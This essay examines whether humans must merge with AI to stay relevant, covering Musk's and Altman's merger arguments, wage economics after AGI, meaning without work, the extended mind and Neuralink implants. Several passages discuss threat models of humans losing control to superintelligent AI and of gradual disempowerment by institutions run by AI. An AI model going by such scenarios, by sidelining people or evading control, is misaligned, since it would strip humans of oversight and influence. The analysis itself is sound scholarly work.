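# Whether humans should merge with machines to stay relevant, and who should decide what is delegated to AI

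## The claim that humans must merge with machines

The idea that people should join their minds to machines to keep pace with artificial intelligence (AI) is decades old. Its best-known modern statement comes from Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. On 13 February 2017, Musk told the World Government Summit in Dubai that he expected a closer "merger of biological intelligence and digital intelligence". He thought the obstacle was bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries per second. ITPro's *Elon Musk* gives the figures as a trillion bits per second for a computer and about ten for a person. Musk proposed a fast interface to the brain that, as quoted in Fortune, "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem".

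The control problem is how to keep an AI doing what people want once it is smarter than they are. The usefulness problem is what purpose people would have once machines did their work better. According to Live Science's *Cyborg Future?*, Musk guessed in the same talk that driverless vehicles would put 12 to 15 percent of the world's workforce out of a job. According to the World Government Summit's own account, he worried more about meaning, since many people get theirs from their jobs. It isn't obvious that one device would solve both problems. An implant might make its owner employable without helping anyone control AI, and everyone might still be out of work even if AI were perfectly obedient.

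Musk made the proposal tentatively in Dubai, saying "maybe", and the summit's report describes merger as one potential path. Some press coverage was firmer. Teslarati's *Elon Musk says human brains need to merge with AI* stated that people must merge with machines to stay relevant. "Relevant" became the common term, although Musk was quoted describing a problem of usefulness, which is narrower.

A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. One that sits inside the skull is an implant. Musk suggested a version of this in 2016 under the name "neural lace", and founded Neuralink, which makes implants, the same year. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In 2017 Musk used the phrase "deep AI" for something similar, which he did not then regard as an immediate threat.

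### How Musk's claim changed

By 2018 Musk was more alarmed. He said in a television interview, which Axios' *Elon Musk* summarises, that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. When *Homo sapiens* became much cleverer than other primates, it pushed them into small habitats and zoos, and Musk thought people might end up the same way. Neuralink's long-term aim was now symbiosis with AI, and he guessed that the necessary link between electrodes and neurons was "on the order of a decade" away.

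He also gave a political reason. If ordinary people could join with AI, governments and large corporations would not have a monopoly on it. This argument is separate from the one about gorillas and could succeed even if merged humans never came close to matching a superintelligence, because it requires only that they keep up with one another.

*Transcript for Elon Musk*, from the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024, contains Musk's fullest account of what humans would contribute to a merger. Neuralink had by then put implants into two paralysed people. Musk said that even a benevolent AI would get bored waiting for a person to finish a sentence, because it would be like talking to a tree. When Fridman asked what use humans would be to a superintelligent species, Musk suggested that they might be a "source of will". He divides the mind into layers. The limbic system, an older part of the brain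 involved in appetite and emotion, produces desires. The cortex, which plans and reasons, is much smarter but spends most of its effort satisfying those desires. Phones and computers already form a third layer, so Musk often says that people are already cyborgs. A superintelligence might be one more layer, working to satisfy the human limbic system.

The argument relies heavily on an analogy between a person's relationship with AI and the cortex's relationship with the limbic system. The cortex and limbic system share a body and a long evolutionary history, and they can't be separated. An AI has no such tie to a person unless somebody builds one.

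In February 2026 Musk largely gave up on the control half of what he had offered in Dubai. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that human intelligence would at some point be less than 1 percent of the total, and that it would be "foolish to assume" people could control the rest. He proposed giving AI the right values, chiefly curiosity about the universe and a regard for truth, in the hope that a curious AI would find humanity more interesting than rocks. Patel objected that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had sought the truth about physics, and nobody would have wanted them to grow more powerful for that reason. When he asked why an AI that was good at science would care about human consciousness, Musk replied that these were only probabilities and that trying was better than not trying. Patel also asked why an AI should find humans more interesting than whatever else it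 could make out of the same material. Musk answered that by eliminating humanity, the AI would gain only a tiny increase in the number of identical robots and lose the chance to see how humanity might evolve.

In July the editor of *The Economist*, Zanny Minton Beddoes, pressed Musk on the same point. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he thought humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years. He saw no way to stop AI, doubted that anyone should press a stop button if one existed, and had decided to "enjoy the ride".

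Musk went further in a conversation with the biographer Walter Isaacson, which was recorded on 6 August and aired on 20 October, according to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). In the Chinese rendering by 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he argues that permanent human control is not feasible in engineering terms, and that a superintelligence would treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without ruling them. In 2018 merger was supposed to prevent the small habitat, but eight years later he described, fairly calmly, something very like it as the expected outcome.

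Musk has similarly changed how he uses his old image of humans as a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In August 2014, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls, he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader" for something digital. On 5 October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* reported that he now thought humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still had concerns about safety.

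Musk still supports merger. AIChief's *Neuralink's Long-Term Goal* reports that he testified in court in late April, most likely of 2026, that AI safety is Neuralink's primary objective and that a close symbiosis makes AI more likely to serve human interests. That is much weaker than claiming that merger would solve the control problem. His remarks leave it unclear whether he thinks merged humans would be an exception to the general loss of control he predicts. His change of mood doesn't refute the argument for merger, but it means that, as of 2026, he can no longer be cited as confident that people can stay in charge.

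### Altman's version, and older ones

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion in *The Merge* (2017), but he argues from conflict rather than bandwidth. If two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, he writes, they will fight, so it would be better for everyone to be on one team. He therefore calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". In the alternative he describes, humans create digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution.

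The argument depends on AI wanting dominance. If people could build very capable systems that didn't want it, there would be no contest for a merger to settle. Altman doesn't discuss this possibility in his post.

He also defines merging broadly. People might plug electrodes into their brains, or they might all become close friends with a chatbot. In his view the process was already under way in 2017, because phones directed what people did and social media feeds determined how they felt. These examples don't make merging sound appealing. He also describes getting addicted to the internet himself and finding it very hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do, which sounds more like losing control to a machine than sharing it with one.

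Altman still held the idea in 2025, when he wrote in a post that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar reported. In *The Merge*, a magazine report on Neuralink's first patient, the journalist Ashlee Vance treats the phrase "the merge" as a common Silicon Valley term for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one.

In 1960 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published a paper called "Man-Computer Symbiosis", in which he hoped that brains and computers would soon work together very closely. The partnership he described involved no surgery. People would set the goals, frame the questions and judge the results, while computers did the routine work that prepares for decisions. Licklider thought that machines might eventually outdo people at all kinds of thinking, and that the symbiosis might be only a temporary, though very productive, stage. In 1993 the mathematician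 and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence would probably arrive within thirty years and end the human era. One of the several routes he listed was an interface so intimate that its user would count as superhuman.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would effectively merge around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). On that schedule, AI would match and then surpass people who had not yet merged with it during the roughly sixteen years in between.

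### The argument in seven premises

Neither Musk nor Altman sets the case out step by step. In what follows, merger means joining a human mind to AI so closely that the two work as one system. The conclusion that humans must merge then seems to need all of these:

1. AI will far exceed unaided humans.
2. Humans who have not merged will then be irrelevant.
3. That would be bad enough to justify drastic steps.
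4. Merger is feasible in time.
5. Merged humans would keep up with AI and keep control.
6. The merged being would still be us.
7. No better option exists.

Musk's comparison with the gorillas is an argument for premises 2 and 3. He talks about bandwidth to support premise 5, arguing that people with a fast enough connection will not fall behind. Premise 6 usually goes unstated, and critics have attacked it directly. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* interprets Altman's best case as human extinction described in friendlier terms, since the result of the merge would no longer be our species.

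The argument needs premise 7 to get from "merger might help" to "humans must merge", and supporters mostly defend that premise by saying that nobody can stop AI. Altman thinks that whatever the laws of physics allow will eventually happen. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes a more political argument. It predicts that real limits on AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and that people will probably accept the risks of AI instead. It concludes that an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" will be among the breakthroughs people need to keep their grasp on the world. Even if all of that is right, it rules out only stopping AI. People might keep building AI without merging with it, and still choose what they delegate to it.

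The claim that humans must merge with machines depends on all seven premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole set about a 21 percent chance (0.8 to the seventh power). That low figure doesn't refute the claim by itself, because most practical arguments look improbable when divided into enough premises. A more modest conclusion, such as that merger is worth researching, could hold even if several of the premises are false.

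### Whether AI will far exceed unaided humans

Premise 1 has the most evidence behind it. In late 2026 the strongest AI systems already beat nearly all people at large parts of mathematics and programming. They work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But they still fall short of good professionals at some everyday research work, such as identifying which findings matter.

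Predicting superintelligence in some fields takes little extrapolation, but predicting it in nearly all fields still rests partly on forecasts. The heads of three leading AI companies, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all predict superintelligence within five years, according to The Nation (2026). Musk told *The Economist* that in roughly five years there would be nothing AI could not do better than humans, "apart from being human perhaps". Kurzweil's prediction of 2029, which once looked far-fetched, is now in line with those of people who run AI companies.

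All four men making these forecasts sell AI, and the article in The Nation, which is hostile to the whole outlook, argues that such views help make AI seem inevitable and fit only for the present tech elite to manage. This is good reason to distrust the dates they forecast, but it does little to undermine their premise, because anyone can test the abilities of existing systems.

Musk's favourite way of making the point, that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence, has a different weakness. He seems to mean quantity, since in the conversation with Patel he compares the "petawatts of intelligence" that run on silicon with those that run on biology. A very large amount of computing could exceed all human brains put together and still be worse than a good nurse at deciding which patient to see first. Premise 1 needs a task-by-task comparison of ability, which total computing power doesn't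 provide. The trend in that comparison does strongly favour AI.

Altman argues more generally that people base their self-worth on intelligence and so like to think of it as singular, when it is more likely a continuum on which they stand slightly above other animals. He considers it arrogant to assume that nobody will ever build anything more intelligent. This is a convincing reason to expect that machines will eventually surpass humans, but not that they will do so within five years.

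The evidence makes premise 1 probable for most intellectual work, but the date is in real doubt. The date matters because merger has to arrive before AI leaves unaided humans behind, or not long after. In 2017 Musk could treat general AI as distant and the interface as the next engineering project. He now forecasts that AI will overtake people in about five years and that they will lose control in perhaps ten. Evidence that superintelligence is close therefore weakens premise 4, because it gives us less reason to expect that brain surgery will keep up with AI.

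The following sections test premises 2 to 7 and examine the main rival to merger, which denies premise 7. On this rival view, humans stay as they are and decide how much of their thinking to delegate before they entrust any values to machines. To delegate is to give another agent the authority to do a task or make a decision on one's behalf. The partnership Licklider proposed in 1960, in which people set the goals and judged the results, is arguably closer to the rival view than to the brain implants Musk wants.

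## What it means for humans to stay relevant

Premise 2 of the merger argument is that humans who haven't merged will become irrelevant, and premise 3 is that this would be bad enough to justify drastic steps. Whether either is true depends on what "irrelevant" means, which tends to shift partway through the argument. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) first discusses AI "threatening the relevance of many human occupations", including that of the professional ethicist, and mentions brain-computer interfaces as one possible response. Shortly afterwards it describes Musk's reasoning as the standard reasoning it has already outlined, but the threat is now that AI will make humans themselves obsolete. This is a different threat from losing an occupation. When electric light put lamplighters out of business, they still had their families, their hobbies and whatever say in public life they'd had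 before.

A person can be relevant because their work is needed, because they influence what happens, or because they have a role that makes life worthwhile. A retired bus driver who votes has some influence, although no employer needs her. An enslaved blacksmith on whom a whole plantation depended had almost no say in anything. An amateur chess player may get one of the great satisfactions of her life from her club, although the economy doesn't need her games and their results affect nothing outside the club.

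The blacksmith's case shows that usefulness doesn't bring influence by itself. Free workers have some power over an employer because they can refuse to work.

### Whether anyone will need human work

The usual argument from economics is that people could still be hired even if AI were better than them at every job, because of comparative advantage. This means how good someone is at a job relative to the other things they could be doing. The economics writer Noah Smith gives an example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026). An AI doctor running on one unit of computing power produces $1,000 of value in an hour's appointment, and a human doctor produces $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 in that hour by doing electrical engineering, so it is better used there, which leaves the appointment to the human doctor.

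Suppose the human doctor could produce only $10 of engineering in the same hour. The total is $1,010 if the AI sees the patient and the human does the engineering, but $2,200 if they swap. The human keeps her job even though the AI is five times better at it, because the AI produces more value doing engineering.

This works only while AI is scarce, as Smith himself says. He argues that there must be some limit on AI that doesn't also apply to humans, and he thinks computing power is a likely one. He complains that readers took him to be guaranteeing good jobs when he had argued only that they were possible.

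Now suppose AI labour is cheap to copy, and data centres multiply until the most valuable job still waiting for an AI is worth $50 an hour. Taking an AI away from other work then costs $50 an hour, so competition brings the price of the AI doctor down to about that. If five hours with the human doctor are worth one with the AI, patients will pay her at most a fifth of that price, or $10 an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine and can find work. When computing was scarce, the same calculation gave a limit of $400, above the $200 that her appointment was worth, so AI didn't hold down her pay.

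Smith answers that abundant AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI and keeps its time expensive. That could happen, but he is thinking of AI's most productive uses, and the price of its time depends on the least valuable use it is still put to. Water is vital, yet a litre from the tap costs almost nothing, because there is enough for people to wash their cars with it. Demand for AI would have to grow as fast as the supply of copies to keep the doctor's wage up.

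Matthew Barnett makes the pessimistic case in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can substitute for human workers in every task. He starts with a standard formula for output, Y = A × L^a × K^b, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output one more worker adds, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Since a is less than 1, adding labour lowers the wage unless capital or technology grows too. If a is 0.6 and AI multiplies the workforce by ten while capital and technology stay fixed, wages fall by about 60 percent.

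Capital and technology wouldn't stay fixed, and Barnett thinks that faster innovation could keep wages rising for many years. He is pessimistic about the long run because investment can't expand land and energy indefinitely, and technology has physical limits. Even 1 percent productivity growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding more copies of AI lowers wages, and an AI may need less energy to run than a person needs to live. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

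### Restrepo's economy after general AI

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) is more reassuring about pay than about whether people will be needed. It defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do all economically useful work with computers, using a finite amount of computing for each task, and assumes that the supply of computing grows without limit. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic.

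He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, moving goods and doing science, while he suggests that supplementary work may include hospitality, crafts, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, whatever comparative advantage people have. If people kept one kind of bottleneck work to themselves, it would limit growth as the rest of the economy expanded, so it would be worthwhile to move AI into it.

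People can keep doing bottleneck work alongside AI, and they earn the value of the computing they save. Supplementary work stays with humans only if it pays less than automating it would cost. Either way, human wages stop growing while the economy continues to grow, and labour's share of income tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that computers might eventually perform 10^54. Even on the higher estimate for the brain, ten billion brains would supply about one part in 10^26 of the total.

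Total wages nevertheless end up at least as high as before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines moving a small, representative group of workers into a zone without AI, where they produce exactly what they used to. If that raised total output, an efficient economy would already have done it. So the group must contribute at least as much to output outside the zone as inside. The result applies to workers as a group, and some could lose a great deal.

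The proof also requires that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would have to outbid data centres for land and energy. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of both, which would limit the damage. Barnett thinks the supply will eventually run short, and this disagreement is the main reason their wage forecasts differ.

Smith shares Barnett's worry about resources and illustrates it with horses. Motor vehicles made it uneconomical to use urban land and human effort to keep horses, and most of the horses disappeared. He adds that growing cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions in late nineteenth-century India. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and own the machines that compete with them. It concedes that comparative advantage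 guarantees that people will have work but not that they will have enough to eat.

Ownership determines whether low wages mean poverty. Barnett stresses that people could live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity even if their labour were worth almost nothing. The economics therefore can't settle who will own the computers, or whether life would be good if nobody needed our work. On the second question, Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, whereas after AGI "we would not be missed".

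### What the labour market shows so far

Employment figures don't yet show anything like this. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from people companies never hired, so it doesn't show up as a wave of layoffs. AI is one possible cause, but it is unlikely to have started the fall, because ChatGPT was only five months old in April 2023 and few companies could have replaced anyone with it.

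Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, found almost the reverse pattern in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026). They compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, measuring each occupation's exposure to AI from records of how people use the AI model Claude. The most exposed occupations had a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, and there was no significant effect for the highest earners. If AI is mainly stopping companies from hiring office workers, it is odd that the clearest damage in this study is to the pay of the lowest-paid workers. Both things may be happening, but neither finding confirms the other.

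Forecasts for the next decade are milder than the long-run models. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy McKinsey expect that the American economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. They estimate that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation and only about one in seven workers could do so with little or no retraining.

None of this is much of a guide to a world with AGI. In Restrepo's model, workers whose tasks AI can't yet do may earn large premiums for a while, because their skills are a bottleneck for everything else. When a breakthrough automates the last of their tasks, their pay suddenly drops to the cost of the computing that could replace them. Good wages before then would not be evidence that their pay will last.

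### Whether people would lose their influence

Losing a job is different from losing any say over the government, the economy or the culture. "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025, published as *Position*) makes the best-known argument that AI could cause the second loss without any revolt.

They begin by arguing that institutions have served people partly because institutions need people to run them. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so a government that ruined its population would ruin itself. Companies need staff, and a set of beliefs survives only if living people pass it on, so a creed that told all its followers to starve would soon die out.

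If AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly all roles, including decision-making, art and companionship, managers and officials will come under pressure to use it, partly because their competitors already do. As AI replaces people, institutions lose a reason to look after them. A state funded by taxing AI companies' profits has less need to keep its citizens productive or content, and less to fear from them if machines do the policing. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse of countries whose rulers can live off oil and neglect everyone else.

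Losses in one area then make it harder to resist losses in another. People might try to use the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of that money on changing laws and opinions. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that even if no AI seeks power, the result could be permanent and could even end in extinction, since keeping people alive and flourishing takes resources that institutions could use for something else.

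One objection is that rights don't depend on usefulness. Pensioners can vote, and people who have never worked can own shares. Tom Davidson makes a similar argument about income in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as rough notes. He argues that if human labour is worth nothing and AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them heavily. He also thinks that people with money would keep their influence over culture because, even if AI produced most of it, humans would pay for it.

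The objection has force, but the comparison with pensioners is weaker than it looks. People respect pensioners' rights partly because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and an institution run by AI would have neither motive. Property rights also depend on someone to enforce them, and unlike a worker, a person whose labour is worthless can't earn back lost savings.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, raised the same doubt in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He imagined a "small rump of legacy humans" who neither produce anything nor decide what happens, but nominally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's. He compared them to monarchs who once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. Still, he thought society might well respect their property, because keeping humans alive would be so cheap.

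The history of the British monarchy gives some support to both sides. British kings still have a great deal of formal authority that they can't use, so a legal title can outlast the power behind it. But the monarchy is a poor precedent for a quiet loss of influence, because kings lost their power partly by force. Parliament's supporters fought and executed one king, and a later one fled after an invasion that many of his subjects welcomed.

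Davidson's more damaging objection concerns who would lose power. He accepts that most people might, as wealth and authority collect in the hands of a few owners, executives and officials, but he doesn't see why those few would lose it too. A group that small could coordinate more easily, and if AI were aligned, meaning that it reliably did what its users wanted, they would have truthful and very capable advisers to warn them. He guesses that complete human disempowerment despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Separately, he thinks that handing decisions to an aligned AI might be good.

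Ordinary citizens lose their influence whether a machine bureaucracy or a few hundred billionaires end up in charge, but the remedy differs. If the danger is a concentration of power among people, it matters who owns AI and who can vote the owners' political allies out of office. Musk's 2018 argument that merger would prevent a monopoly on AI addresses this concern, but only if ordinary people could get implants about as good as the ones the rich have.

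Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises stories of gradual disempowerment for including plenty of feedback that makes things worse and none that restrains the process. He points out that societies notice what is happening to them, and they argue, organise and fight. Smith mentions one current example, Bernie Sanders's call for a hard cap on data centres. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but mainly to explain why they might fail. Jedlička is probably right that this makes disempowerment look smoother than it would be. His alternative isn't altogether reassuring, because he expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

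How much influence people could lose also depends on how capable and powerful AI becomes. Bales concludes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI might disempower people in various ways, but that the most radical ones require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. Given how quickly AI is improving, the prospect of extremely powerful AI looks less speculative than it used to, but the political part of the case remains very uncertain. Kulveit and colleagues have identified a real support for human influence that AI could remove, but they haven't shown that the other supports, such as law, ownership, habit and the threat of revolt, would then fail too.

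### Whether a worthwhile life requires being needed

Even a rich and politically secure population might feel that it had nothing worth doing. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that paid work is bad for most people, in ways they often fail to notice, and that we should welcome its automation. He is more worried about machines taking over the other things people do to make a difference. If AI makes the discoveries and solves the social problems, good things still happen, but human effort no longer brings them about.

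Danaher uses the term "cyborg utopia" for a future in which people upgrade themselves by merging with technology, so that they remain the ones who solve the world's problems. He takes the idea seriously but doubts that the technology will arrive soon, and he worries that upgraded people would stay trapped in the competition that makes work so bad. He prefers a "virtual utopia," in which people stop trying to keep up and devote themselves to games and other low-stakes pursuits. This doesn't require a headset, since chess and many crafts would count.

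He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but she wants to get it there by hitting it with a club from a long way off. Because she wants to make the shot herself, a robot that holes every shot takes nothing from her.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that AI is safe and that politics has gone well, then asks what would be left for people to do. Losing paid work would be shallow redundancy, because people could still fill their time with leisure. In deep redundancy, leisure would lose much of its point too. People exercise partly to stay healthy, but a drug might do that better. They study partly to know things, but a machine might put the knowledge straight into their heads. Even parents might wonder whether a robot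 would raise their children better.

Bostrom answers that much would survive. Life could still contain pleasure, rich experience and activities that people value for their own sake. People could also give themselves artificial purposes, for example by setting a goal and ruling out the easy way of reaching it. Some purposes would come from other people and from traditions. If your grandmother asked you to look after her garden yourself, a robot gardener couldn't do what she asked.

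Games clearly have value even for people who aren't the best at them. Erler and Müller call Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a narrow superintelligence, yet chess clubs have carried on for almost thirty years since. Nearly everyone who enjoys an activity already knows of somebody who does it better, and if that made the activity worthless, most people's lives would have been worthless long before AI.

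But this reply is somewhat incomplete. A mediocre doctor is useful today because the best doctor has only so many hours, which is comparative advantage again. The mediocre doctor's patients would miss her if she left. If there were unlimited copies of a better doctor, they wouldn't, and she would lose the knowledge that her effort makes other people's lives go better. Playing chess can't replace that knowledge, because nobody relies on her to play.

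Some human contributions would remain valuable because they depend on who makes them. A child wants her own father at the school play, not a more attentive spectator. Friendship is similar, although AI companions may compete for some of the time people now give one another. Being needed by particular people in this way has never required outstanding ability, and it isn't obvious that a faster brain would help. Losing other ways to contribute would be hardest on people who get their sense of purpose from serving strangers, and for them the loss could be serious.

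### Which sense the merger argument needs

The merger argument works only if "relevant" means having influence. If it means being needed for work, premise 2 becomes fairly plausible in the long run, but premise 3 is hard to defend. People who own shares in AI, or whose government taxes it on their behalf, can live well without wages, and paying them a dividend would make more sense than performing surgery on the whole population. Merging might not even restore their wages, because Restrepo's ceiling would also apply to a merged worker. The human part of her could earn no more than the cost of the computing that would replace it.

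If relevance means having a worthwhile role, premise 2 is false for many people, as the chess clubs show. But the doctor who wants to be of service does lose something important. An implant would restore it only if she and the implant together did useful work that AI couldn't do as well without her.

Premise 3 is much stronger if relevance means influence. Musk's gorillas lack this kind of relevance, and it protects the other kinds, since people with no say can't be sure of keeping their dividends or their free time. Danaher's players and Bostrom's utopians depend completely on whoever runs the machines. But on this reading, premise 2 is only a serious possibility. The threat would come from institutions that no longer needed people, and people can address that threat directly through laws about ownership, taxes and voting, whether or not anyone merges.

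Supporting premise 2 with evidence about jobs and premise 3 with fears about losing control makes the argument look stronger than it is. Musk's pairing of the "usefulness problem" with the "control problem" makes this easy to do. Fewer office jobs and falling pay are evidence that AI is replacing some human work. Showing that unmerged humans will lose their influence also requires showing that their votes and property will no longer give them influence once their labour isn't needed.

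## What would count as merging, and what can be built

Premise 4 of the merger argument is that merger is feasible in time. Nobody can judge that without knowing what counts as merger, and people have used the word for everything from befriending a chatbot to copying a brain into a computer. The main possibilities, from loosest to closest, are:

1. Using a tool, as when someone types a question to an AI and reads the answer.
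2. Relying on a device so steadily that it arguably becomes part of one's mind.
3. Having an interface that reads signals from the brain and sends them to a machine.
4. Having an interface that also writes signals into the brain.
5. Replacing brain tissue with hardware that does the same job.
6. Uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer.

The order is rough. An implant that moves a cursor sits inside the skull but does the same job as a computer mouse. Someone who can't find her way home without her phone depends on a machine for part of her thinking, although she has no implant.

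### When a device becomes part of a mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known case for counting outside objects as parts of a mind in "The Extended Mind" (1998). In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes too.

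Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same about Otto, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. They argue that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it should still count when part of it happens outside.

They don't count every object as part of a person's mind, and would exclude an encyclopedia that she opens once a year. Otto's notebook qualifies because he consults it constantly, can get at it easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each fact when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this condition is necessary.

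One reply is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers answer that this complicates the explanation for no benefit, just as it would to say that Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that a close connection to a thinker doesn't make something part of the thinking. They argue that marks in a notebook mean something only because people have agreed on how to read them, whereas thoughts don't depend on such agreement.

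Even if Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, his case does little to support the merger argument, because the notebook only brings him roughly level with Inga, who has none. An AI system also meets their conditions less well than the notebook does, because it produces answers its user has never considered, and the company running it can change it overnight. Someone who accepted all those answers automatically would meet the condition about trust, but she would seem to be following the system's output rather than enlarging her own mind.

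### Why befriending a chatbot isn't enough

Altman's loosest form of merging is close friendship with a chatbot, though Truthdig objects that this does not sound like a true merge. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's mind might extend into another's. In an unusually interdependent couple, for example, one partner could serve as the other's memory. A chatbot that knew all your appointments might likewise count as part of your mind, as might a good secretary, but because you relied on them rather than because you were friends.

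If friendship counts as merging, premise 4 is trivially true, because many people already confide in chatbots. But premise 5, that merged humans would keep up with AI and keep control, loses its support, since being friends with a chess grandmaster doesn't make someone better at chess. At the opposite extreme, merging also has to include uploading, which Altman called "the full-on-crazy version" to The New Yorker in 2016, according to The Nation. Telling people they must merge is useless advice if it could mean either continuing to confide in a chatbot or abandoning their bodies.

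A mind and an AI presumably need a close, two-way exchange of information to work as one system. A device that only reads the brain can carry a person's commands, but the AI's answers still reach her through her eyes and ears, as they do for everyone else. So the kind of merger the argument needs starts roughly where an interface both reads from the brain and writes to it. The boundary isn't sharp, because glasses that kept an AI's advice in view all day would also put information into the brain, through the eyes.

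### How an implant reads the brain

Noland Arbaugh was paralysed from the neck down in a lake accident in 2016. On 28 January 2024, he became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. Vance describes how a surgeon in Phoenix removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement. The device is about the size of an American quarter. According to Fortune (2024), it has over 1,000 electrodes on dozens of threads, each thinner than a human hair.

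A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which an electrode next to it can pick up. Software counts the spikes at each electrode every few hundredths of a second. To calibrate the system, the user tries to follow a target on a screen, so that the software can match the recorded brain activity to a known intention.

Suppose one neuron fires 40 times a second when the user tries to move right and 10 times when he tries to move left. The decoder, the program that turns spikes into commands, could set the cursor's sideways speed by how far the neuron's rate is above or below 25. A second neuron might do the same for up and down. Real decoders combine many noisy channels because no single neuron is reliable. The user also watches the cursor and corrects it, much as people do with an unfamiliar mouse.

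Arbaugh chooses his own chess move, and the decoder works out where he wants the cursor to go, not what he thinks about the position. The motor cortex is a convenient place to start because researchers can ask someone to attempt a particular movement and see which neurons respond. It is harder to do this with a half-formed idea. A researcher quoted in Built In's *What Is Neuralink?* said that even if we could record every neuron in the brain at once, we wouldn't know what to do with the data.

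Some of Arbaugh's threads later pulled out of place. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* put his device at 10 to 15 percent of its intended function. Better software made up for much of the loss. According to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, from the fan site ElonX, he set a personal record on the 133rd day after surgery with only 15 percent of the electrodes active.

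### What implants could do by late 2026

The number of people with Neuralink implants rose from two in August 2024 to 21 by January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and to more than 30 by late November, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Seven people took part in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's British trial. An engineer quoted in Constantin's *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (2026) estimates that only about a hundred people have received implanted interfaces from all companies and universities combined.

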